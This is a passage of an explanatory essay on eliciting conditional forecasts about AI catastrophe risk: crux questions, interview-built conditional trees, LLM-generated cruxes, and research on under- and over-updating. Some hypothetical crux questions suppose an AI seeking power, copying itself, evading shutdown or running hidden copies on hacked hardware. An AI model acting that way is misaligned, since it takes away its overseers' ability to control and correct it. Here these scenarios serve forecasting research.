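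For outcomes before 2100, widening the list of harms cuts the ratio between the two camps' estimates from about 250 to less than 5, because skeptics thought a terrible outcome with survivors was far more likely than extinction. But the gap in percentage points grows slightly, from 25 to 27. It falls to 10 points only when the period is extended.

How much the camps seem to disagree therefore depends on which outcomes are counted. In a comment on the summary by Forecasting Research Institute and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. His probabilities were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, but he thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind.

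The two camps largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The skeptics gave a 20% chance that people would build such AI without using it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Some skeptics also expected physical abilities to lag behind mental ones, and a long tail of important tasks to keep needing people. James said that their view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd century or later. An alarming event in 2030 might therefore raise a skeptic's estimate for 2200 much more than their estimate for 2100, but the crux questions were only about 2100.

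## Can interviews find questions that would move forecasters more?

The cruxes in the 2023 adversarial collaboration came out of a debate, and participants expected to learn little from most of them. Perhaps nobody had thought of the right questions. From May 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried another way of finding them, by interviewing experts one at a time. The interviews produced what McCaslin and colleagues call conditional trees, diagrams that link nearer-term events to a distant outcome through conditional forecasts. The distant outcome in this case was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

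### Building a tree

Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction and described the main forces that might raise or lower it. The interviewer then asked which events by 2030 would raise that probability most, counting only events the interviewee thought at least 10% likely. After some brainstorming, the interviewee chose the best event, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new estimate of extinction if it happened. They then imagined themselves in that world and repeated the exercise for 2050 and 2070. For example, someone who started at 10% might go to 20% after the 2030 event and 35% after the 2050 event.

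A complete tree repeats the exercise on every branch, including those where an event doesn't happen. The interviews followed only one path, usually the one where the danger kept growing. Interviewers also didn't ask how likely each event was, beyond the 10% minimum, and later regretted it. Nobody can calculate a crux's value of information (VOI) without those probabilities, so other people had to rate the questions afterward.

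Staff turned the experts' ideas into questions with definite answers. One expert proposed the arrival of AI that plans and understands its strategic position, in Carlsmith's sense. The finished question was whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed. Another expert imagined AI shutting many people out of some important part of public life, as a blacklist does, followed by an inadequate response. Staff called the exclusion "administrative disempowerment", set thresholds for it, and left the inadequate response out of the question. A "yes" requires, for example, that AI systems in some country freeze the assets of 1% of the population for over a year, or keep 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

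The institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Thirteen of the experts put the risk of extinction above 10%. The interviews produced 75 questions.

Seven superforecasters later filled in a complete tree for four of these questions:

- AI causes administrative disempowerment by 2030.
- A panel of experts concludes by 2030 that pathogens able to cause extinction are possible and will probably become affordable.
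- By 2050, AI kills more than a million people without any human intending it, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the danger.
- By 2050, developers try to shut down an expensive AI system because it has sought power.

The adversarial collaboration treated each crux separately. Here, each person divided 100% probability among the sixteen possible combinations of answers, estimated the probability of extinction under each one, and saw the overall estimate this implied.

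| What happens | Group's estimate of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | 0.94% |
| Neither the pathogen finding nor the million deaths | about 0.5% |
| Both the pathogen finding and the million deaths | 6.21% |
| None of the four events | about 0.3% |
| All four events | about 10% |

The group gave a 2.8% chance that the pathogen finding and the million deaths would both happen, but that scenario accounts for almost a fifth of its total estimated risk of extinction. Even after all four events, the group's estimate would be below the concerned experts' current one.

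The starting figure of 0.94% is odd because the superforecasters had averaged about 0.25% in July 2023. Before finishing the tree in 2024, one of them raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five kept theirs the same. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or thinking through scenarios might explain the increases. In a simple average of seven people, someone at 4.2% contributes 0.6 percentage points, so the tree may largely reflect one person's view.

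### Interview questions against popular ones

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions to find the best ones. All eight had taken part in the adversarial collaboration and were skeptical of AI risk. Staff drew up a shortlist from these quick judgments and those of colleagues standing in for concerned experts. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They eventually rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting sites. Eleven concerned experts rated some of the same questions, and four to six of them answered each one.

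Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the ten popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions had an average percent of maximum (POM) of about 1.2% and were nine times as informative as the popular ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in forty (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

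| Question and deadline | Source | Superforecasters' mean POM | Experts' mean POM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual (2050) | Interviews | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI causes administrative disempowerment (2030) | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI (2050) | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
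| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible (2030) | Interviews | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention (2070) | Interviews | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned (2070) | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence (2027) | Platform | 0.28% | not asked |
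| An AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test (2030) | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| An AI outscores graduate students on an exam designed to favor them (2040) | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harm, as the skeptics had in the adversarial collaboration. The experts also found some of those questions informative, but put much more weight on whether anyone had managed to align AI. Both subjects were less common among the popular platform questions. When McCaslin and colleagues sorted the two full sets by topic, 20% of the labels in the interview set concerned harms from AI and 20% concerned alignment, compared with 7% and 12% in the platform set. Nearly half the platform labels concerned AI's capabilities or investment in it.

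The wording of the question about a capable and aligned AI lets the two groups read the same answer differently. The experts would raise their estimates by half, on average, if no such system existed by 2070. The superforecasters would lower theirs slightly, perhaps because they took its absence to mean that nobody had built artificial general intelligence at all.

Experts also expected to learn far more from later events. Their average POM was 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 and 0.63% for those resolving by 2030, a difference that remained after removing any single question or respondent. This supports the suggestion that cruxes about 2030 explain little because most of the century will still be ahead. The superforecasters' averages for the interview questions barely differed, at 1.5% and 1.2%.

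A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked why experts would become so much more worried after administrative disempowerment, since it might also prompt governments to act. The institute replied that very few experts had answered and that this kind of harm might not provoke a strong response. The superforecasters' top question avoids this problem because a "yes" requires the response to have failed. They would multiply their estimates by 23 on average after a "yes", but they gave it only a 6% chance. Adding conditions to a question makes a "yes" change estimates more but also makes it less likely, so it does not always raise VOI.

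### How much of the advantage comes from the interviews?

The result depends heavily on a few people's answers. One superforecaster gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance and would raise their estimate of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, for a POM of 25%. Without that answer, the question's mean would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the interview questions' ninefold lead among 2030 questions would shrink to about sixfold. The high score of the question about a million deaths is also due to one person's answer.

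The forecasters' own answers were unstable too. Two months earlier, in the one-minute round, the person with the POM of 25% had given answers that implied a POM of 1.8% on the same question. Every superforecaster who answered the question about deep learning revenue in that round gave it a value of zero, yet it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between ratings in the one-minute round and the longer survey was 0.03. The two sets of ratings agreed much better on questions with later dates, largely because the question about a million deaths scored far above the rest both times.

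The comparison also gave the interviews an advantage, because most of the 13 interview questions had passed a screening for informativeness, while staff chose the platform questions for popularity. Staff picked two of the interview questions at random from those that had scored in the bottom half with both groups of screeners, so these two give an idea of what unscreened questions were like. One had a POM of 0.02%, lower than most of the platform questions, and the other had 0.26%, just below the best platform question. A fairer test would have put all 265 platform questions the institute had collected through the same screening. But the one-minute ratings were a crude filter, so screening may explain only part of the difference.

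McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that people on forecasting sites mostly pick questions they find interesting in themselves. The popular set included whether an AI could make a good feature film from a prompt and whether a language model could beat a top grandmaster at chess. Both had a POM that rounded to 0.00%. Experts who were asked for signs of extinction unsurprisingly came up with better ones, but a government that relies on popular forecasts to monitor AI could still benefit from knowing how little those forecasts bear on extinction risk.

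It is unclear whether concerned experts would see the same advantage. They rated only two of the platform questions: the exam against graduate students, which came third of the 13 questions they saw, and the Turing test, which came last. Their mean POM works out at about 3.1% for the interview questions and 2.2% for the two platform questions, a much smaller lead than among the superforecasters.

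The study also did not test whether interviews find better questions than months of debate. The skeptics' best 2030 crux in the adversarial collaboration had a median POM of 1.15%, which can't be compared directly with the 3.55% because that figure is a mean that one person raised sharply. Even going by the means, the best question would leave about 94% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and the experts' favorite would leave 85% of theirs.

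### Opening the questions to the public

More forecasters would have helped with most of these problems. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues posted the ultimate question on Metaculus, along with four of the best indicators and four questions that each combined one of those indicators with extinction. They also posted versions on Manifold. They suspected that such technical questions would be less fun to forecast than the usual ones, and few people answered them.

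The indicator questions drew fewer forecasters than the question about extinction. By October 2025, 76 people had forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), and their combined estimate was 2%. The indicator about power-seeking, Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, had 12 forecasters and an estimate of 70% in October 2024. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had 16 forecasters and an estimate of 7.9% in January 2025. Manifold's question of the same name was at 34% in December 2025, after only a handful of people had bet. By comparison, one of the popular Metaculus questions in the study had attracted 424 forecasters, and the Manifold question about films 1,023 traders.

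One indicator also changed meaning when it became a Metaculus question. *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) assumes the deaths occur and asks only whether the response will be inadequate. Its December 2024 estimate of 69%, from 22 forecasters, therefore can't be compared with the 6% chance that superforecasters gave to both the deaths and an inadequate response.

### Questions written by language models

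Interviews are expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues found that experts were more willing to propose questions than to rate them. The researchers suggested that language models might do some of the work. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a study with coauthors from the Forecasting Research Institute, tested how well models can do this. It replaced human raters with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability.

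Eight models each wrote one crux for each of 293 market questions. A model received up to ten news articles and had to choose a crux that would be settled within a particular 30-day period. Another model later determined the answer and when it became known. The researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after, using the divergence from the VOI formula.

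We can observe how a market's price moved only after the answer that actually came, so the VOI of a single crux remains unknown. But if prices obey conservation of expected evidence, meaning that the expected price after the answer equals the price before it, the average divergence over many cruxes estimates their average VOI. Dai and colleagues checked 2,088 cases and found that, at every price level, the average price afterward was within one percentage point of the average before. The estimate still includes price movements caused by other news during those two days.

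Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 0.016 bits. (A question at 50% has one bit of uncertainty.) Choosing a moment at random would score 0.007 bits, and choosing the moment of greatest movement with hindsight would score 0.129. Only two other models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, did significantly better than random timing. No model could reach the hindsight score, since some price movements are noise or surprises. Scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.90), so newer models may well do better. The researchers could not include the latest models, which might already have learned the outcomes in training.

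Dai and colleagues also gave three other models the answers to the cruxes and asked them to forecast the market questions. The answers to Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes improved the models' average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176, so the cruxes that moved prices also helped predict the outcome.

Small differences in wording greatly affected how questions scored. One market question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated one about whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The market moved when police made arrests, so the first question scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, after traders had already adjusted, so the second scored 0.002 bits.

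Other researchers give models more explicit instructions for finding cruxes. One prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) has a model list four to eight sub-questions and keep those on which reasonable forecasters would disagree. This filter could find the sources of a dispute, but it would miss an event if forecasters agreed on how likely and how alarming it was. A prompt in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for sub-questions with "high entropy", meaning that their answers are far from certain. Some uncertainty is necessary, because a crux can't provide more information about the ultimate question than there is uncertainty about the crux itself. But it isn't sufficient, since the superforecasters gave the Turing test question a 43% chance of a "yes", close to maximum uncertainty, and still expected to learn almost nothing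 from it.

Researchers can't use market prices to grade cruxes about human extinction in the same way. Nobody could collect on a winning bet, so traders have little reason to push the price toward their real estimate, and few events in a 30-day period would change a forecast for 2100 enough to be distinguishable from noise. A language model can quickly generate hundreds of candidate cruxes, but someone still has to make conditional forecasts to choose among them.

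## What can go wrong when people are asked about hypothetical evidence?

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median estimate of AI catastrophe was 18% if the US government adopted at least five of twelve suggested AI policies by 2030, and 27.8% if it didn't. The gap of about ten points may overstate how much the group expected the policies themselves to reduce the risk. A government that adopts such policies probably also takes AI seriously in other ways, and a forecaster who learned of the policies might lower their estimate partly for that reason.

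### Effects and inferences

People asked to suppose that an event happens can consider what it would cause, with everything else held fixed, or what they would infer about the world on learning that it had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their wording allowed both readings, and judge from participants' comments that most people chose the second. Xander, a concerned participant, took a year of 15% economic growth to mean that extremely capable AI had arrived and had not killed everyone within that year. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether participants thought an event would itself be good or bad.

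The two readings can even point in opposite directions. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of regulation that lowers the risk but passes because AI has become alarming. Suppose a forecaster believes the following:

| | AI is alarming by 2030 | AI is not alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that regulation passes | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe without regulation | 40% | 10% |
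| Risk of catastrophe with regulation | 30% | 7.5% |

Regulation cuts the risk by a quarter in both situations. If it were certain to pass, the overall risk would be 14.3%, compared with 19% if it could never pass. But if the forecaster learned that regulation had passed, they would infer that AI was probably alarming and raise their estimate from 16.3% to 21.7%. If they learned that it hadn't passed, they would lower their estimate to 12.9%.

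Participants sometimes mixed the effects of a finding with inferences from it in one answer. Riley thought that if METR found dangerous capabilities, the finding would make an adequate policy response more likely, which is an effect. Riley also thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer, which is an inference, and wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out."

Someone watching for warning signs needs to know what an event would imply about the risk, so the question should begin "Suppose you learned that...". A government deciding whether to pass a law needs to know how the law itself would change the risk. It could ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the law passes, which breaks the link between the law and the circumstances that usually produce it. This works less well for a war or a new AI capability, because it is hard to imagine a coin toss deciding whether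 either happens in an otherwise unchanged world.

### One wording, several events

Alex Lawsen, who commented on the study, pointed out that the two camps may have pictured different events when they read the same question. Participants' comments on the METR question support this. Blake, a skeptic, gave a "yes" a 15% chance because evaluators might pressure a model into the behavior under artificial conditions. Blake's figure for a model that did this unprompted in the real world would have been "far, far lower". Zoe, a concerned participant, imagined a harder test, in which copies of an AI kept running undetected after people tried to shut it down, perhaps on hardware it had hacked into. Zoe gave a "yes" one of the lowest chances in that group.

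A conditional forecast is an average over all the ways the event could happen. Suppose two people agree that a weak version of the METR finding would leave the risk at 1% and a strong version would raise it to 20%. One thinks a "yes" answer has a 95% chance of being the weak version, so their conditional forecast is about 2%. The other puts that chance at 50% and forecasts 10.5%. They seem to disagree about what the evidence would mean, but they would give the same estimate once they saw which version had happened.

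Rosenberg and colleagues expect better wording to reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Researchers can also describe a weak and a strong version of the evidence and ask for an estimate after each. If two people still disagree about the strong version, they probably disagree about what that evidence would mean.

Questions should also name a judge whom both sides trust. A panel chosen by the concerned group would have decided whether researchers had found a theoretical solution to alignment, so a skeptic whose estimate didn't change after a "yes" may have doubted the panel rather than the value of a solution. Wesley, a concerned participant, thought the answers to the question about published examples of instrumental subgoals depended so heavily on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless".

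### Ten minutes or an hour

Participants considered the pair of escalating AI disasters twice, for about ten minutes and later for about an hour. The medians changed considerably.

| | Concerned, ten minutes | Concerned, one hour | Skeptics, ten minutes | Skeptics, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disasters | 9% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they happen | 37% | 17% | 0.32% | 1.3% |

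The concerned group first treated the disasters as a sign of higher risk and later as a sign of lower risk, while the skeptics' conditional forecast rose fourfold. The concerned group's one-hour answers ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median of 17% doesn't show how widely its members disagreed about what the disasters would mean.

One possible explanation is that people with ten minutes think about the deaths, while people with an hour also think about how governments would respond. Discussing a milder incident, Blake said a warning shot could lower the risk if it caused enough alarm.

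Besides allowing more time, the one-hour version included clarifications that Rosenberg and colleagues added during the study. Attacks by AI drones in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence could have happened without AI. An attack by a terrorist who used AI to build a much deadlier bioweapon would count. Losses in a company's market value would not count as damage. A concerned participant who had first imagined an AI acting on its own might find a terrorist's attack less informative about AI systems' goals. The two medians may also come from different sets of people, because some of the concerned group did not answer the quick version.

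A cleaner test would ask the same people the same question twice, once with little time to think and once with more, and report how far each person's answer moved. If an hour of thought typically moves a conditional forecast by 20 points, an expected update of two points calculated from the quick answers means very little.

### Medians that fit nobody

On the quick version of the METR question, the concerned group's median estimate was 20% after a "yes" and 12% after a "no". Both are below the group's starting median of 25%, as though either answer would be reassuring. One person whose estimate would fall after either answer would violate conservation of expected evidence, yet both of the concerned group's conditional medians are below 25% on 18 of the 37 questions.

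Changes in participants' overall estimates and missing answers explain some of this, but it can happen even when everyone answers and is perfectly coherent. In this invented group, all three members give the crux a 40% chance:

| | Estimate now | If the crux happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 25% | 44.5% | 12% |
| Second member | 25% | 10% | 35% |
| Third member | 11% | 20% | 5% |
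| Median | 25% | 20% | 12% |

Each member's current estimate is the correct average of their two conditional forecasts. The medians match the concerned group's figures because a different member has the middle value in each column. The medians don't show that the first two members would react to the crux in opposite ways.

The simplest remedy is to publish each person's complete set of answers, as Rosenberg and colleagues did for some cruxes. For example, on a question about an AI deceiving human experts, a participant called Zoe would go from 21% to 18% after a "yes" and to 21.3% after a "no", which is coherent.

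If readers need one set of figures for the group, researchers can average the members' probabilities for each combination of outcomes and calculate the conditional forecasts from those averages. For the invented group, this gives 20.3% now, 24.8% if the crux happens and 17.3% if it doesn't. These figures are always coherent, but one extreme member of a small group can strongly influence them.

### Cruxes in combination

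By 2030, forecasters will know the answers to nearly all the cruxes, but Rosenberg and colleagues asked about each one separately.

Suppose a forecaster at 10% thinks each of two events is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Either event alone would raise the estimate to 25%. If the events are independent signs of danger, the likelihood ratios multiply to 9, and seeing both would raise the estimate to 50%. If the second event almost always accompanies the first, seeing both would raise the estimate only to about 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that many of their cruxes are related. For instance, AI is more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI by itself in a world where METR finds power-seeking AI.

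Asking about every combination of answers is impossible, because 37 yes-or-no questions have about 137 billion. The conditional trees that seven superforecasters completed covered four questions and sixteen combinations. A more modest approach is to choose two cruxes that seem related and ask about all four combinations of answers.

People also differ in which questions they consider related. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Arjun, who thinks two questions are so correlated that one is redundant, and Bernice, who considers both essential. Arjun might see both as tests of whether institutions are competent, while Bernice might think a government can handle one crisis well and another badly. The essay proposes that each forecast on the other's cruxes to find out whether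 they disagree about the probabilities or about how the questions are connected.

### Changes too small to write down

The skeptics' median value of information was zero on 17 of the 37 questions. Many skeptics probably thought the events were irrelevant, but a forecaster may also report no change when the change is too small to write down. If Blake had rounded to one decimal place on the METR question, all three estimates would have been 0.2% and the crux would have seemed worthless.

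Some skeptics avoided very small numbers. Participant 16 first estimated 0.2%, but got a figure about a hundred times smaller by working through a series of narrower questions. They explained that they had been "hedging up", partly because they disliked forecasting 0% and felt they shouldn't use so many digits. They then lowered their estimate only to 0.1%. Someone who believes 0.002% but writes 0.1% could raise their real estimate tenfold and still have no reason to change the written one.

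People also make mistakes with very small numbers. The lowest starting estimate in the study, 0.0000001%, was a typing error. The participant said they had entered one in ten million instead of one in a million, but 0.0000001% is one in a billion.

Researchers can reduce these problems by letting people give answers such as "1 in 50,000" and by asking separately whether an event would raise the estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged. They can also ask for a ratio, such as "twice as likely". Every answer should use the same format, since switching between odds and percentages can change people's estimates.

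### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

A forecaster who gives a crux a 1% chance of happening is 99% sure that their estimate for a "yes" will never apply. Even if the crux happens, people may not know until 2100 whether a catastrophe follows. Forecasters therefore face almost no penalty for careless conditional forecasts and get no feedback that would help them improve.

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-range questions, rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, so the rewards don't have to wait for the outcome. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why this might encourage accuracy. If each team expects the others to aim for the truth, the best way to match them is to do the same. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly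 assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and rewarded others for predicting the real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group.

The method suits conditional forecasts because researchers can score forecasts for both "yes" and "no" using other people's answers, without waiting to find out which one happens. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose using such methods to test how well forecasters predict one another's judgments of how informative a question is.

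But reciprocal scoring can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. A forecaster who has noticed something the others missed will score better by predicting the others' wrong answer than by giving the right one. The method's success on checkable questions is encouraging, but on those questions people had some basis for expecting others to find the right answer. A skeptic and a concerned expert could predict each other's estimates of AI catastrophe perfectly and still differ by 25 percentage points. Researchers should ask people for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's, and tell them which group to predict.

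In a conditional prediction market, traders instead bet money on an outcome on the condition that some event happens, and get their money back if it doesn't. In principle, the price shows the probability of the outcome given the event. A bet on human extinction can't pay out, so a market would need a nearer outcome, such as the estimate that a fixed panel of forecasters gives in 2031. The price would then show how traders expect informed opinion to move, but not whether that opinion is right.

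Even a well-designed conditional market gives only conditional probabilities, which need not reflect cause and effect, as Dynomight points out in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, which discusses a proposal to choose policies by using prediction markets, gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels of it tend to be richer and thinner and to exercise more, so traders should expect them to be less likely to die even if the vitamin itself does nothing. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* considers a market on whether the United States will suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton becomes president. Whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea affects both the election and the chance of an attack, so the market price is misleading about how electing Clinton would change that chance.

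These markets can also rank a government's options in the wrong order, which makes them misleading even if the government only needs to know which option is safer. In the regulation example, traders who shared that forecaster's beliefs would price catastrophe at 21.7% with regulation and 12.9% without it, and a government that followed the prices would reject a law that cuts the risk by a quarter. One proposed solution is for the government to promise to decide at random in a small share of cases, and to let bets stand only in those cases. That could work for a minor rule that many towns are considering, but few governments would decide national AI policy at random.

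The objection matters much less for cruxes used as warning signs. Someone deciding how worried to be after an event should consider everything the event reveals about the world, including its causes.

### A model questionnaire

The following questions use the METR crux as an example. Before answering, respondents read a definition with examples of what would and wouldn't count, and learn who will make that judgment. They can give percentages or odds, with as many digits as they like, but use the same format throughout. Each person answers alone, then answers the same questions again a week later without seeing their earlier figures.

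1. What is the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100?
2. What is the chance that, by the end of 2030, evaluators find that an AI system can copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down?
3. Suppose it is January 2031 and you learn that evaluators have found this. Taking into account everything this would tell you about the world, what chance would you give a catastrophe? Is that higher than, lower than or exactly the same as your first answer?
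4. Suppose you learn instead that they have not found this. Answer the same two questions.
5. Your answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 imply an overall chance of catastrophe, which is shown here. If it differs from your first answer, which of your answers would you change, and why?
6. What is the most likely way for evaluators to reach such a finding? What would your estimate be if the AI had only kept spare copies on rented servers during a test? What if it had survived a month of attempts by a government to shut it down?
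7. Suppose an AI may also, without being asked, write and deploy a better AI by 2030. How likely is it that both events happen, only the first, only the second, or neither? What would your estimate of catastrophe be in each case?
8. What do you think the median answers to questions 3 and 4 will be among the other skeptics, and among the other concerned respondents? (The most accurate predictions earn a prize.)
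9. If the crux is a policy, suppose a coin toss decides whether the government adopts it. What would your estimate be after each result?

Question 5 requires care. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a forecaster who starts at 10% but whose answers about a crux imply 13%. The essay treats this mismatch as a sign that the crux is informative and leaves it in the calculation. But suppose the forecaster would say 13% whether or not the crux happened. The VOI formula would then give the crux 0.0020, nearly half the score of the worked example at 20%, even though its outcome would not change the forecast. The forecaster moved from 10% to 13% just by thinking about the crux, so researchers should record that change separately and calculate the expected update from the revised figures.

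## Do people generally revise their probabilities too little?

A questionnaire can record how much forecasters expect to revise their estimates, but not whether that amount is right, because nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for evidence such as an AI accident. In the 1960s, psychologists studied revision using problems in which anyone can calculate the ratio, and most participants revised their probabilities too little.

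In a typical "bookbag-and-poker-chip" experiment, the researcher describes two bags of colored chips, picks one bag at random, draws some chips from it and asks how likely it is that they came from a particular bag. In a standard example from the psychologist Ward Edwards, one bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is 30% red and 70% blue. The researcher draws eight red chips and four blue ones, and asks for the probability that they came from the mostly red bag.

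Each red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other, and each blue chip is 3/7 times as likely. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, leaving four red chips and a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6. The odds started even, so the probability that the sample came from the mostly red bag is 29.6/30.6, or about 97%. Most people say 70% or 80%. A single red chip would justify 70%, so people who give that answer have revised their estimate only as much as they should have after one chip.

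In three experiments reported in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that people usually revised their probabilities less than Bayes's rule requires. Edwards called this shortfall conservatism. It didn't depend on the starting probabilities or grow with the amount of data, but it did shrink when each piece of data was less diagnostic.

The economist Daniel Benjamin reviewed this literature in 2019 and concluded that revising too little was by far the more common error. The error can be measured with the logarithm of the odds, which each red chip should raise by the same amount. In pooled results from 16 papers, people's log odds rose only about a fifth as fast as they should have as the evidence got stronger, or about two fifths as fast when the researchers paid for accuracy. People did much better after a single chip, moving about 70%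 of the correct distance on average, or 86% if they were paid.

### Three explanations for conservatism

One explanation is that people misjudge how diagnostic the evidence is. The mostly red bag produces exactly eight red chips out of twelve about 23% of the time, and the other bag less than 1% of the time. Someone who thinks the other bag does so 8% of the time, and who applies Bayes's rule correctly to that mistaken figure, will get a ratio of about 3 and answer 74%.

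Another explanation, misaggregation, is that people understand each chip but combine them badly. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe a case closer to AI risk, in which people fail to see that two weak signs of a rare event can add up to strong evidence. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and two independent signs of it each have a likelihood ratio of 10. Either sign alone raises the chance to about 9%, and both together raise it to about 50%. A person who averages the two results stays at about 9%.

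A third possibility is that people revise their beliefs correctly but report them inaccurately. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, attributed the error to how people respond, since they may be reluctant to state extreme odds whatever they privately think. The skeptic who admitted "hedging up" from a much smaller estimate of AI risk was doing something similar.

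Misaggregation can't explain the shortfall after one chip, because there is no other evidence to combine it with. Response bias doesn't explain it well either, since the right answer after one chip is usually moderate. Response bias better fits what happened when researchers replaced the chips with measurements from a bell curve. People were close to Bayes's rule for ordinary measurements and revised too little mainly for extreme ones.

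The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found a more striking failure in 1972. They used two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked X and the other with one third, and varied the sample size.

| Sample | Correct answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 X, 2 O | 80% | 68% |
| 8 X, 4 O | 94% | 70% |
| 40 X, 20 O | 99.9999% | 70% |

The median answer hardly changed because two thirds of the cards in every sample were X. People seem to have judged by that proportion and ignored the sample size, which fits either misjudged diagnosticity or misaggregation. Later experiments found that people give sample size some weight, but too little. All three explanations are probably partly right, and their importance varies with the task.

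### Weak signals and strong ones

Nearly all of these experiments used fairly strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) point out in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that the signal was at least 60% reliable in every study Benjamin reviewed that gave people one symmetric signal. They suspected that people would revise their probabilities too much when the evidence was weaker.

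Their first experiment had 500 participants. Each saw one card from one of two decks, with proportions such as 202 diamonds out of 337 cards, and gave the probability that it came from each deck. Almost everyone moved their estimates in the right direction, but they treated very weak signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong ones as about two thirds as strong. Participants overreacted to cards that were less than about 64% reliable (a likelihood ratio of about 1.8) and underreacted to more reliable ones.

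Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people know which way to move their estimates but have only a rough idea of how far. Because people don't fully trust their own guess about the strength of a signal, they adjust it toward a moderate value, so they move too far on weak evidence and not far enough on strong evidence. The pattern was stronger among people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking and in the early rounds, when participants had little practice, which supports this explanation.

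Decks of 337 cards are far from everyday life, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after a made or missed shot. A first-quarter basket is only weak evidence of who will win. The fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the proper weight, and fourth-quarter shots less than two thirds of the proper weight.

Prices in sports betting and stock options showed a similar pattern. The researchers couldn't calculate the right answer for these prices, so they used the rule that a coherent forecaster's squared changes in probability should, on average, match the fall in uncertainty. Option prices moved too much when expiry was months away, and by about the right amount or too little in the last two weeks.

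Other researchers have also found that the direction of the error depends on the task. In Fan, Liang and Peng's (2022) *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, people given the same information underreacted when they judged the hidden state of the world, such as which bag the chips came from, and overreacted when they forecast a future outcome. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predict overreaction in complex settings with noisy signals.

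### What these patterns predict for AI cruxes

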